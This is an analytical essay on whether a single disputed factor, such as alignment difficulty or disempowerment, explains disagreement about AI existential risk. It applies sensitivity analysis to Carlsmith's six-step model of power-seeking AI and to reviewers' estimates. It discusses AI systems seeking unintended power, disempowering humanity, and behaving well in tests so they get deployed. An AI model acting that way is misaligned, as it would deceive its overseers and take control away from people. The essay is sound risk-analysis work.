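# Whether one disputed factor decides the question of AI catastrophe, and whether its specialists are then the experts

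## What would it mean for one factor to decide the question of AI catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers and forecasters have been estimating for years how likely artificial intelligence is to cause one, and their answers range from a small fraction of one percent to tens of percent. Many of them break the question into factors: how soon very capable AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it behave as its makers intend, and whether it could take power from people who resisted. They estimate each factor and multiply the results.

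People can agree on much about the future of AI and still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. In a 2023 study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and a worried group put it at 20%. Yet both groups thought it roughly 90% likely that AI would by then outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work.

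Suppose two people agree on every factor but one, and the agreed factors multiply to 25%. One person puts the last factor at 80% and gets an overall probability of 20%. The other puts it at 0.4% and gets 0.1%. Their results differ two-hundredfold solely because they disagree about that factor.

Several things have to be true before knowing one disputed number would settle the question of AI catastrophe and make the specialists who study that number the people to ask. A real estimate makes these conditions easier to see.

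### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits one kind of AI catastrophe into six claims and gives each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, deliberately limited the paper to a catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. This excludes human misuse of AI, for instance.

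Carlsmith's figures are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another is true, and mathematicians write the chance of B given A as P(B | A). The chance that both are true is then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and a club calls off half its matches when it rains. The chance that it rains and the club calls off the match is 30% × 50%, or 15%. The 50% must be the club's cancellation rate on rainy days, not its rate over all days. With six claims, we multiply six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier claims are true.

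| Step | The claim in plain words | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), makes and carries out plans, and plans with a realistic picture of what power over people would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build and use such AI | 80% | 52% |
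| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build a version that will not seek unintended power once in use than a version that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until practically all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
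| Catastrophe | That loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls the AI in the first row "APS systems", short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The 65% is based on Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress as of April 2021, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith offers almost no argument for it in the text and invites readers with other forecasts to use their own.

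The main reason to expect incentives for planning and strategic awareness is that both will be useful for many jobs people want AI to do. "Incentive" is used in a slightly odd sense here. If customers want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer ones that aren't. The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work just as well.

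The alignment step compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. The claim would be false if safe systems were hard to build but dangerous ones were so visibly dangerous that nobody wanted to use them. A dangerous system could look attractive by behaving well in tests so that it gets released. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, but notes that it requires a fairly specific pattern of goals and that developers will be watching for it. Competition may still push some developers to release systems they have doubts about.

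A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith puts the chance of failures on that scale at 65% because the earlier steps already assume that dangerous systems are easier to make and tempting to use. He doesn't put it higher because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures that come early enough for people to react. He gives the next step, disempowerment, 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of the end of human control, and governments and companies would presumably be fighting back by then.

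For the last step, Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Someone could accept the first five steps and still doubt the sixth, for example because they expect the AI systems in charge to build a good world. Carlsmith gives this possibility little weight, but admits to not having thought much about the step.

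The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't involve all six steps. For example, a system that was unattractive to deploy might get loose by accident. In May 2022 he raised his total estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith acknowledges that none of these numbers is firm. Low guesses at every step give a total of about 0.1%, and high guesses give about 40%. His central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are salient. This uncertainty matters to whether one factor decides the question, because a "dominant factor" can be the one that accounts for most of the uncertainty in one person's estimate or the one that accounts for most of the disagreement between people's estimates. These may be different factors. For example, a person may be unsure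 about alignment and quite sure about disempowerment, but still differ from a neighbour mainly over disempowerment.

The argument can also be divided into different steps. A three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix assigns 65% to people being able to build the systems, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a disempowerment bad enough to be a catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. The figure for alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 35% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look worth using. Both figures depend on such assumptions, so an expert asked for "the chance that alignment is hard" would need to know which ones to make.

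Other writers divide the same argument at different points. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes five core claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals at odds with human goals from the claim that some such systems will seek power to achieve them.

### Alignment, takeoff speed and cruxes

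Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build capable AI systems that do not seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes bad goals from bad performance. An AI system that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share has performed badly, but it was still trying to do its job. A misaligned system competently pursues something its makers did not want, much like an employee who steals from the firm.

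Carlsmith also separates full alignment from practical alignment. A fully aligned system would never act on bad goals in any situation the laws of physics allow, while a practically aligned one never does so in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, but the six steps need only practical alignment, which depends partly on how capable the system is and where people use it. Two researchers could therefore agree about how hard full alignment is and still write different numbers in the third row.

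Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It has no row of its own in the table. Carlsmith treats it as affecting the later steps, because a rapid jump in ability leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them between the first warning shots and the arrival of systems that people cannot stop. But he does not assume a fast takeoff, and he thinks serious danger is possible without one. He also notes that fast progress need not break from the existing trend or leave one company or country far ahead of the rest, though these ideas are often grouped together.

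Some people give takeoff a much bigger role. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, producing a huge jump in ability. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this the group's biggest disagreement with the "normal technology" view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two camps wrote together for Asterisk, describes the same split. One side expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research, while the other expects steady year-on-year improvement. So at least two factors are candidates for the one that matters most, and one of them is missing from the most explicit list.

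Forecasters and online debaters often discuss this question in terms of "cruxes". *Crux*, an entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a crux for a belief as a second belief that, if you changed your mind about it, would change your mind a lot about the first. If learning that alignment is easy would make someone stop worrying about catastrophe, alignment difficulty is a crux for that person. The Forecasting Research Institute used the word more narrowly in its study, for short-term indicators, usually resolving by 2030, that would be expected to shift a group's estimate the most.

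A factor can be a crux for two people without being the dominant factor in their disagreement. Suppose both say that the risk of AI catastrophe depends on alignment, and both put alignment difficulty at 40%. Alignment then explains none of the difference between their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. So when people call alignment "the crux", they may be telling us only what their own conclusion depends on, not why their opponents disagree.

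### The single-domain claim

With these terms in place, the tempting thought from the start becomes an argument in four steps. Call its conclusion the single-domain claim.

1. One factor accounts for most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe.
2. That factor is the subject of one field.
3. The field's specialists know the factor's value better than other people do.
4. Knowing the factor's value is enough to judge the whole.

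Therefore the specialists in that field are the experts on AI catastrophe as a whole.

Alignment difficulty is the natural candidate for the deciding factor, since alignment research is a field with people who work in it full time. The same argument could be made for takeoff speed or any other factor. It is attractive because nobody can master machine learning, military strategy, economics and moral philosophy all at once. If people already agree on most of those subjects, a layperson could skip five rows of the table and find the people who know the sixth.

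Step 1 is needed because several modest disagreements can produce a large gap between two people's totals. Totals of 20% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 200. Two people could reach them by multiplying six probabilities and differing by a factor of about 2.4 on each, always in the same direction. If a specialist resolved one of those disagreements, the totals would still differ by a factor of about 80.

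Step 2 is needed because a factor in someone's model may not match a field, meaning a group of people with shared training and methods. For example, whether AI systems could disempower humanity is one row in the table, but computer security, weapons, biology and politics all bear on it. If the dominant factor were like this, there would be no single group of specialists to treat as the experts.

Even where a field exists, its members may not be able to estimate the factor, which is the issue step 3 addresses. Seismologists know far more about earthquakes than anyone else but still cannot say which day the next big one will strike. The argument requires specialists to be better than others at estimating the factor, and knowing the literature on it is not enough.

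The argument depends most on step 4, which is also the easiest step to overlook. Unlike the other three, it concerns the factors that are not in dispute. The two imaginary people agree that these factors multiply to 25%. If the right figure is 2.5%, a specialist who settles the disputed factor will bring them to agree on a total that is ten times too high. Settling the factor that explains why people differ is enough to establish the risk only if the shared figures are right, or if that factor carries so much information that errors elsewhere hardly matter.

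This matters to anyone who has to choose an adviser. The main rivals to the specialists are superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. The idea comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched in 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, identified the superforecasters. Big Think reports that they had no relevant expertise but beat the experts four years in a row. Some of those experts were intelligence analysts with access to classified data.

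Specialists and superforecasters give different answers about the risk from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had both groups debate threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. A government that chooses between them is therefore, to a fair extent, choosing which risk estimate it will get. Consulting "AI experts" in general doesn't solve the problem, because research on alignment and catastrophic risk often meets with scepticism from experts too, as Field (2025) points out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

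Superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's six steps and reached a lower overall probability of catastrophe than he had. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), he moved his estimate somewhat towards theirs, but not far. He was unsure how much to defer to bare numbers on long-range questions when the arguments behind them had not persuaded him. He was even less inclined to defer on the sixth step, which he regards as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics.

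If the single-domain claim is right about alignment, a ministry can ask alignment researchers for the probability of the whole catastrophe and plan around their answer. A funder who wants to reduce the disagreement should then pay for better evidence on alignment before anything else. If the disputed factor belongs to several fields, the ministry needs a panel and someone competent to combine its members' estimates. If specialists have no edge in estimating their own factor, superforecasters might do equally well. And if the other factors are still open, alignment researchers can fill in only one row of the table, and the ministry has to find other people for the remaining five.

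## How is a dominant factor measured, and what does the measure leave out?

The single-domain claim starts from the premise that one factor accounts for "most" of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. Engineers and environmental scientists use sensitivity analysis to find out which of a computer model's many uncertain inputs matter most. It measures the percentage of the variation in the model's output that each input is responsible for. Anyone can compute the same percentages for a product of probabilities like Carlsmith's.

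These percentages are useful, but it is easy to read too much into them. Even if a factor accounts for more than 90% of the variation in a risk estimate, someone who knows only that factor can overstate the risk about twentyfold.

### Shares of variance

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance of a quantity's possible values from their mean. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the mean is 3%, each value lies 2 percentage points away, and the variance is 4.

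An obvious way to measure an input's importance is to ask how much the variance of the output would fall if we knew the input's true value. We don't know it, so we average over all the values it might take, as Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues explain in *sensobol* (2021), a guide to software for this kind of analysis. Hold the input at one possible value, let everything else vary, and note the mean output. Do the same for each of its other possible values. The variance of those means, divided by the total variance of the output, is the input's first-order share:

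first-order share of X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the output, and E[Y | X] is the mean output for a given value of X. Statisticians also call these shares Sobol' indices.

Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is A × B, where A might be the chance that alignment is hard and B the chance that everything else needed for a catastrophe then happens. A is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, B is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.06, and the two are independent.

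| | B = 0.04 | B = 0.06 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| A = 0.9 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

The four possible risks have a variance of 4.41. The two row means, 0.5% and 4.5%, have a variance of 4, so A's first-order share is 4 / 4.41, or about 91%. The column means have a variance of 0.25, so B's share is about 6%. The remaining 0.16, about 4%, comes from the interaction between A and B. Raising B from 0.04 to 0.06 adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk when A is low, but 1.8 when A is high.

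A factor's total share is its first-order share plus every interaction it takes part in. Equivalently, it is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew everything except that factor:

total share of X = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

A's total share is about 94% and B's about 9%, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between A and B. The number of terms grows quickly with more factors. Six factors have 63, counting each factor alone and every pair, trio and larger group. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) recommends reporting only the first-order and total share of each factor, which would mean 12 numbers for Carlsmith's model.

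A common shortcut is to change one number at a time, resetting each before changing the next. From the lowest case in the table, 0.4%, raising A alone adds 3.2 points and raising B alone adds 0.2. Adding both effects to 0.4% gives 3.8%, but the actual risk with both factors high is 5.4%. The missing 1.6 points come from the interaction between A and B, which this method cannot detect because it never raises both together.

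The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) represents all the combinations of inputs as a cube with the analyst's best guess at its centre. Changing one input at a time never takes the analyst outside the largest ball that fits in the cube, so it misses the corners. With three inputs, the ball fills about half the cube. With six it fills about 8%, and with ten, a quarter of one percent. For a product of probabilities, the highest risk is in a corner, where every factor is high at once. Yet of the 280 highly cited papers in the review, 34% changed one input at a time, while 41% varied the inputs together.

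### Which factor to study first, and which to ignore

Sensitivity analysts have two aims that are easy to confuse. In factor prioritisation, they look for the input whose true value, if known, would most reduce the uncertainty in the output. In factor fixing, they look for inputs they can set to any value in their range without affecting the output.

The first-order share is the right measure for prioritisation, and analysts widely use it to rank inputs. The *Primer* points out that the ranking is still a bet. It identifies the factor that is best to measure on average, but the true value of another factor might turn out to be more informative.

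An analyst deciding whether a factor can be fixed at a single value needs its total share. If that share is zero, the factor makes no difference to the output anywhere in its range. A first-order share of zero doesn't establish this, as an example in the *Primer* shows. The output is a sum of four products, each a weight times a score, much like an index that ranks countries using weights chosen by experts. Each score averages zero, so changing a weight doesn't change the average output, and every weight has a first-order share of zero. But a larger weight spreads the output further in both directions. The largest weight has a total share of 58%, yet an analyst who looked only at first-order shares might discard it.

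This extreme case can't arise in a product like Carlsmith's, because probabilities are never negative, but the distinction still matters. "Most of the disagreement is about alignment" is a prioritisation result. Concluding that alignment researchers can judge the whole risk would require a fixing result for every other factor.

In the A × B example, the claim comes close to passing this test, because B's total share is only 9%. A specialist who learned that A is 0.9 could use the middle value for B, estimate the risk at 4.5%, and be wrong by no more than 0.9 percentage points, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

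But the specialist has also relied on knowing that B is around 0.05, which keeps the risk below 5.5% however hard alignment turns out to be. Someone who knew only that A is 0.9, and treated the rest of the argument as a formality, would put the risk at 90%, which is 25 times too high if the risk is 3.6% and 17 times too high if it is 5.4%.

The shares cannot show them this. If both values of B are multiplied by ten, to 0.4 and 0.6, every share stays the same, but the highest possible risk rises from 5.4% to 54%. Shares describe how much a factor varies, while B matters here because of its level. A successful fixing result lets an analyst ignore where a factor falls within its range, but somebody still has to know the range.

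How much B matters also depends on the decision. The *Primer* uses "factor mapping" to mean finding which inputs push an output past a threshold. Suppose a government will act if the risk is above 1%. Then A alone determines whether it acts, because both risks in the top row of the table are below 1% and both in the bottom row are above it. If the threshold is 5%, the risk exceeds it only when both factors are high. On the yes-or-no question of whether the risk exceeds 5%, A and B each have a first-order share of one third, and their interaction has the other third. A is no longer dominant, even though no one's views about the factors or the risk have changed.

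### Percentage points or logarithms

People who disagree about AI catastrophe often differ by a large multiple, and percentage points are an awkward way to describe that. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 0.1% is as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition:

log(risk) = log(A) + log(B)

The interaction disappears, because raising B by half now adds the same amount whatever A is. This makes it possible to divide a disagreement neatly among the factors. Let L₁ be the log of one factor, and let L be the log of the whole product. Across a group of estimates,

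share of factor 1 = Cov(L₁, L) / Var(L)

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. The shares add up to 100% because the covariances of the parts with the whole add up to the variance of the whole.

With only two estimates, a factor's share of the gap is the log of the ratio between the two people's figures for that factor, divided by the log of the ratio between their totals. If one person's figures for A and B give 0.9 × 0.06 = 5.4% and another's give 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4%, they differ by a factor of 9 on A, 1.5 on B and 13.5 overall. A's share of the gap is then log 9 / log 13.5, or 84%, and B's is 16%.

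Shares can also be below 0% or above 100%. If the first person had said 0.04 for B and the second 0.06, their totals would be 3.6% and 0.6%. A's share would be 123% and B's would be −23%. Their disagreement about B would partly cancel their disagreement about A, so resolving B alone would move them further apart.

In a larger group, a factor's share includes its covariance with the other factors as well as its own spread. If some forecasters were pessimistic about everything and others optimistic about everything, alignment would get a large share partly because their views on it correlate with their views on the other factors. If those forecasters then agreed on alignment, their other differences might remain. The percentage-point shares from the previous section have a related problem, since the standard method assumes that the inputs are independent.

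The choice of scale can change which factor is dominant. It hardly matters in the A × B example, where A's share is 91% in percentage points and 97% in logarithms. But suppose we replace B with C, a step whose probability is probably 0.5 but has a one in ten chance of being only 0.001. In percentage points, A has a first-order share of 78% and C has 13%. In logarithms, A has 26% and C has 74%. The ranking reverses, even though the beliefs are the same, because a tiny value of C brings the risk down to nearly zero, which is a modest change in percentage points but an enormous one in ratios.

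Variance-based shares stay the same if we shift or stretch the output scale, as *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes, but not if we transform it nonlinearly, for example by taking logarithms. In practice the effect may be small. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a study of groundwater, relies on the expectation that inputs that matter on one scale will also matter on the other.

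Nuclear waste models show that this isn't always safe. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, examined models of two hypothetical German repositories. In one, 25 of the 3,000 runs produced half of the variance in the peak radiation dose. In the other, the rate at which the sealed waste area closes up had the largest first-order share for most of the simulated period, reaching about 20%. When Becker compressed the dose scale so that a few high doses counted for less, that input's share fell to at most 12%, and the initial permeability of a seal had the largest share, at up to 38%.

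Becker avoided plain logarithms when choosing the new scale, because a doubling near the legal limit may matter far more than a thousandfold change in a harmless dose. The same objection applies to AI risk. A logarithmic scale treats the difference between 0.0001% and 0.1% as equal to the difference between 0.1% and 100%. The logarithm is also undefined if a forecaster gives any step a probability of zero.

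I think the right scale depends on its purpose. Logarithms are suited to explaining why one person's estimate is 200 times another's, while percentage points are suited to a government that cares about how much expected harm a policy would prevent.

### The ranges people assume

Shares also depend on how wide a range the analyst gives each factor. Changing B's possible values from 0.04 and 0.06 to 0.01 and 0.09 leaves its mean at 0.05. But with A still at 0.1 or 0.9, A's first-order share drops from 91% to 38% without any new information about A. B's first-order share is also 38%, and the interaction has the remaining 24%.

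In most sciences, measurements limit how far an analyst can move the ranges, but experts may still disagree about what the ranges should be. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2018) cites a count of nineteen different probability distributions that researchers assigned over ten years to climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. It also cites tests on a crop model in which uncertainty about the input distributions overturned the ranking of the most important variables in 22% of cases.

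There are no past cases of AI catastrophe from which to measure the ranges, so people have to judge how far their own estimates, such as 40% for alignment difficulty, might move if they knew more. Someone who has spent years reading about alignment may have heard many opposing arguments and give it a wide range, but give disempowerment a narrow one after thinking about it for an afternoon. Alignment would then come out as the dominant factor, even though the narrow range for disempowerment mostly reflects how little the person has looked into it.

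Modellers may also be tempted to choose convenient ranges. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues warn that honest ranges may produce an embarrassingly wide result, which gives modellers a reason to "massage" the inputs until the output looks more acceptable, and recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainties. Any claim that one factor dominates AI risk should get the same check, starting with the factors that supposedly don't matter.

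### Catastrophe or survival as the product

Carlsmith's six steps all have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. We could instead list things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, such as someone finding a way to make powerful AI safe, the leading developers all using it, and nobody stealing an unsafe system. The product of their probabilities is then the chance of survival, and the remainder is the risk.

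A disagreement can look larger or smaller depending on whether the factors are multiplied to give the chance of catastrophe or the chance of survival. Suppose one person puts the chance that alignment is hard at 1% and another puts it at 10%. Their figures differ tenfold in a product that leads to catastrophe, but a product that leads to survival uses 99% and 90%, which differ by a factor of only 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the same disagreement could account for most of the gap between their results in the first product and almost none of it in the second. The reverse is true for two people who put the chance at 90% and 99%.

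Framing also affects what happens when people admit they are unsure of their numbers. If catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability of exactly 60%, the risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If each step's probability is instead uncertain, with equal chances of being 30% or 90% independently of the others, it still averages 60%.

The most common outcome is three low steps and three high ones, which gives a risk of 2.0%. This is also the median, the middle value when all 64 combinations are put in order. Being less sure about the steps has therefore lowered the median risk from 4.7% to 2.0%. The mean risk is still 4.7%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the added uncertainty hasn't made the world safer. A few high-risk combinations offset the many low-risk ones. The worst combination, with all six steps at 90%, has a risk of 53% and accounts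 for 60% of the variance.

If the same six numbers are instead treated as steps to survival, exact figures of 60% give a 4.7% chance of survival and a 95.3% risk of catastrophe. Adding the uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival to 2.0%, so the median risk rises to 98.0%, while the mean risk stays at 95.3%. Wider uncertainty therefore lowers the median risk when the numbers are steps to catastrophe and raises it when they are steps to survival, but doesn't change the mean in either case.

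The mean is the right figure for someone who has to act on a single probability. If a coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that never does, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. An argument that AI risk is low because the median falls once we allow for uncertainty depends on its framing. The list of steps also matters, because someone who is moderately confident about each of six propositions will get a risk of about 5% if the propositions lead to catastrophe and about 95% if they lead away from it.

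### Doubt within a person and disagreement between people

An analyst can compute each factor's share from the values one person considers possible or from several people's best guesses, and the dominant factor may differ between the two.

Suppose Maria and Tom both think A is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Each is certain about B, but Maria puts it at 0.01 and Tom at 0.6. Maria thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 0.9%, with a mean of 0.5%. Tom thinks it is either 6% or 54%, with a mean of 30%.

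A accounts for 100% of the uncertainty in each person's estimate but none of the sixtyfold gap between their means, because Maria and Tom hold exactly the same view of A. If researchers discovered that A is 0.9, Maria's estimate would be 0.9% and Tom's would be 54%, which still differ by a factor of 60.

If an analyst pooled all four possibilities, B would have a first-order share of 43%, A would have 29%, and the interaction would have 28%. Those shares don't describe Maria's beliefs, Tom's beliefs, or their disagreement. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke split the total variance into the average of the variances under each distribution and a part that comes from differences between the distributions. For Maria and Tom, 57% of the pooled variance is uncertainty within each person and 43% is disagreement between them.

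The first premise of the single-domain claim is about disagreement between people, so evidence that individual forecasters feel least sure about alignment doesn't support it. A funder who wants Maria and Tom each to become more certain should pay for research on A, but one who wants them to agree should pay for research on B.

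## Do estimates built from the same six steps share one dominant factor?

Between 2021 and 2023, three groups of people gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps or a close variant. Their answers mostly count against the premise that one factor accounts for most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. Alignment difficulty accounts for the largest share of the disagreement in only one group, and only because of one person's estimates. Disempowerment, the step at which practically all of humanity permanently loses power, is a stronger candidate, but its share varies from about a quarter to about two thirds.

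The people who collected these numbers did not calculate each factor's share. The shares below are new calculations from the published figures. All but one set use the logarithmic scale.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's paper and estimated probabilities for its argument. Nine gave a figure for each of the six steps, and Carlsmith's own figures make ten complete sets. The last column is the product of the six figures.

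| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
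| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest of the ten people's estimates is about two million times the lowest. Alignment difficulty accounts for the most variation, at 47%, followed by disempowerment at 36%, incentives at 9% and high-impact failures at 6%. Timelines and the final step together account for about 1%.

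But most of this variation comes from Thorstad's row, which accounts for 78% of the variance. Its product is about 18,000 times lower than the next lowest. The order of the two leading factors also depends on how Thorstad assigned two tiny numbers. If Thorstad had swapped them, putting alignment at 0.5% and disempowerment at 0.1%, the product would be the same, but disempowerment would lead by 47% to 36%. I doubt anyone can judge with much confidence which of two such unlikely claims is five times less likely than the other.

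The table shows the shares with and without Thorstad. The last column covers all ten people and is in percentage points. It uses the standard method, which treats the ten answers to each step as equally likely and independent of the answers to the other steps.

| Factor | All ten, logarithms | Without Thorstad, logarithms | All ten, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% | 7% |
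| Incentives | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 47% | 25% | 18% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% | 22% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| Interactions | none | none | 31% |

Without Thorstad's estimate, alignment and disempowerment each account for a quarter of the variation, and timelines and high-impact failures account for a little less. If we measure the variation in percentage points, we can include Thorstad's estimate without it dominating the result, because a near-zero risk is then just another low number. On that measure, disempowerment accounts for slightly more than alignment, but interactions between factors account for more than any single factor, because a high total requires high figures at every step.

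Leaving Thorstad out may be unfair, because the disagreement that most needs explaining is between people who think the risk is negligible and people who don't, and Thorstad is the only person in the table who thinks it is negligible. But this also means that the 47% mostly reflects one sceptic's views, and another sceptic might have different reasons. A second anonymous reviewer, missing from the table for lack of an alignment figure, did have different reasons for putting the total below 0.001%. That reviewer thought the AI systems were almost certain to arrive by 2070 and serious failures were more than 80% likely, but put disempowerment far below 1% and the final step, which the reviewer may have misread, lower still. Those two low estimates made the total so small, whatever figure the reviewer had in mind for alignment.

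### Swapping one number at a time

A more direct test is to replace one person's figure for alignment with another's and see how much of their disagreement remains. If Thorstad accepted Carlsmith's 40%, a 400-fold increase, the product of his six estimates would rise to about 0.009%. That is still nearly 600 times lower than Carlsmith's 5%, mostly because Thorstad thinks disempowerment is 80 times less likely than Carlsmith does.

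Garfinkel and Kokotajlo are a less extreme pair, at 0.4% and 44%. If Garfinkel accepted Kokotajlo's 75% for alignment, Garfinkel's product would rise to 2%, but Kokotajlo's would still be more than twenty times higher.

Leaving Thorstad aside, the highest product in the table is 108 times the lowest. If a discovery about alignment led the other nine people to settle on 40% for that factor, the highest would still be 45 times the lowest. If they settled on 40% for disempowerment instead, the ratio would be 34. Agreement on both would reduce it to 19, which is still the difference between a 0.5% risk and a 10% one.

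Aschenbrenner's estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, but none of the difference comes from alignment difficulty. They gave identical figures for that step, for incentives and for high-impact failures. Timelines account for 42% of the gap, disempowerment for 30% and the final step for 28%. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from other AI systems and from control over computing power. He also thought that if nobody corrected them, their values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours.

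In this comparison, the factor that contributes most to the gap with Carlsmith varies among the nine reviewers. It is alignment for four of them (Garfinkel, Levinstein, Nanda and Thorstad), disempowerment for two (Kokotajlo and Lifland), high-impact failures for two (Tarsney and the anonymous reviewer in the table) and timelines for Aschenbrenner. The anonymous reviewer gave the highest figure for alignment difficulty, 80%, but an overall estimate of 2%, because they expected people to learn from early failures before anything worse happened.

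### The best case for alignment

A defender of the single-domain claim could reply that these swaps are artificial because people's answers to different steps are correlated. The four reviewers whose products are higher than Carlsmith's all put alignment difficulty at 65% or more. Among the nine people other than Thorstad, those who thought alignment was harder also tended to think disempowerment was more likely (the correlation between the logarithms of the two figures is 0.75). A discovery about alignment might therefore change someone's figure for disempowerment too, and close more of the gap than swapping one number does.

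The nine reviewers' answers to the alignment question predict much of the variation in their products, but so do their answers to other steps. The alignment answers alone predict 56% of the variance in the logarithm of the products, compared with 58% for timelines, 61% for disempowerment and 64% for the final step, whose figures only run from 50% to 98%. With nine people, the differences between these percentages mean very little. Several steps predict the product about equally well because reviewers who were optimistic about one step tended to be optimistic about most of them.

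But those answers may all come from something else, such as how competently a person expects governments and companies to respond, so none of them is necessarily the cause of the disagreement. A discovery about alignment might not change that expectation.

Warning shots, meaning smaller failures that come early, may be one such shared cause. Five of the twelve reviewers brought them up in their written objections. Kokotajlo thought a lot of optimism about AI depended on them, and saw many ways that suitable ones might never arrive. Both anonymous reviewers hoped they would lead to corrections. Nanda wanted to make them a separate variable. They bear on whether systems in use do serious damage and whether people could then stop those systems. Like takeoff speed, they may be what people disagree about, even though Carlsmith's list has no row for them.

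Wallace, another reviewer missing from the table, raised a different problem with the list. Wallace suspected that nobody would learn how to build such capable AI without also learning a good deal about how its goals work, which would make timelines and alignment partly the same question. Wallace put the chance of the systems arriving by 2070 at only 10%, but gave higher figures than Carlsmith for both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

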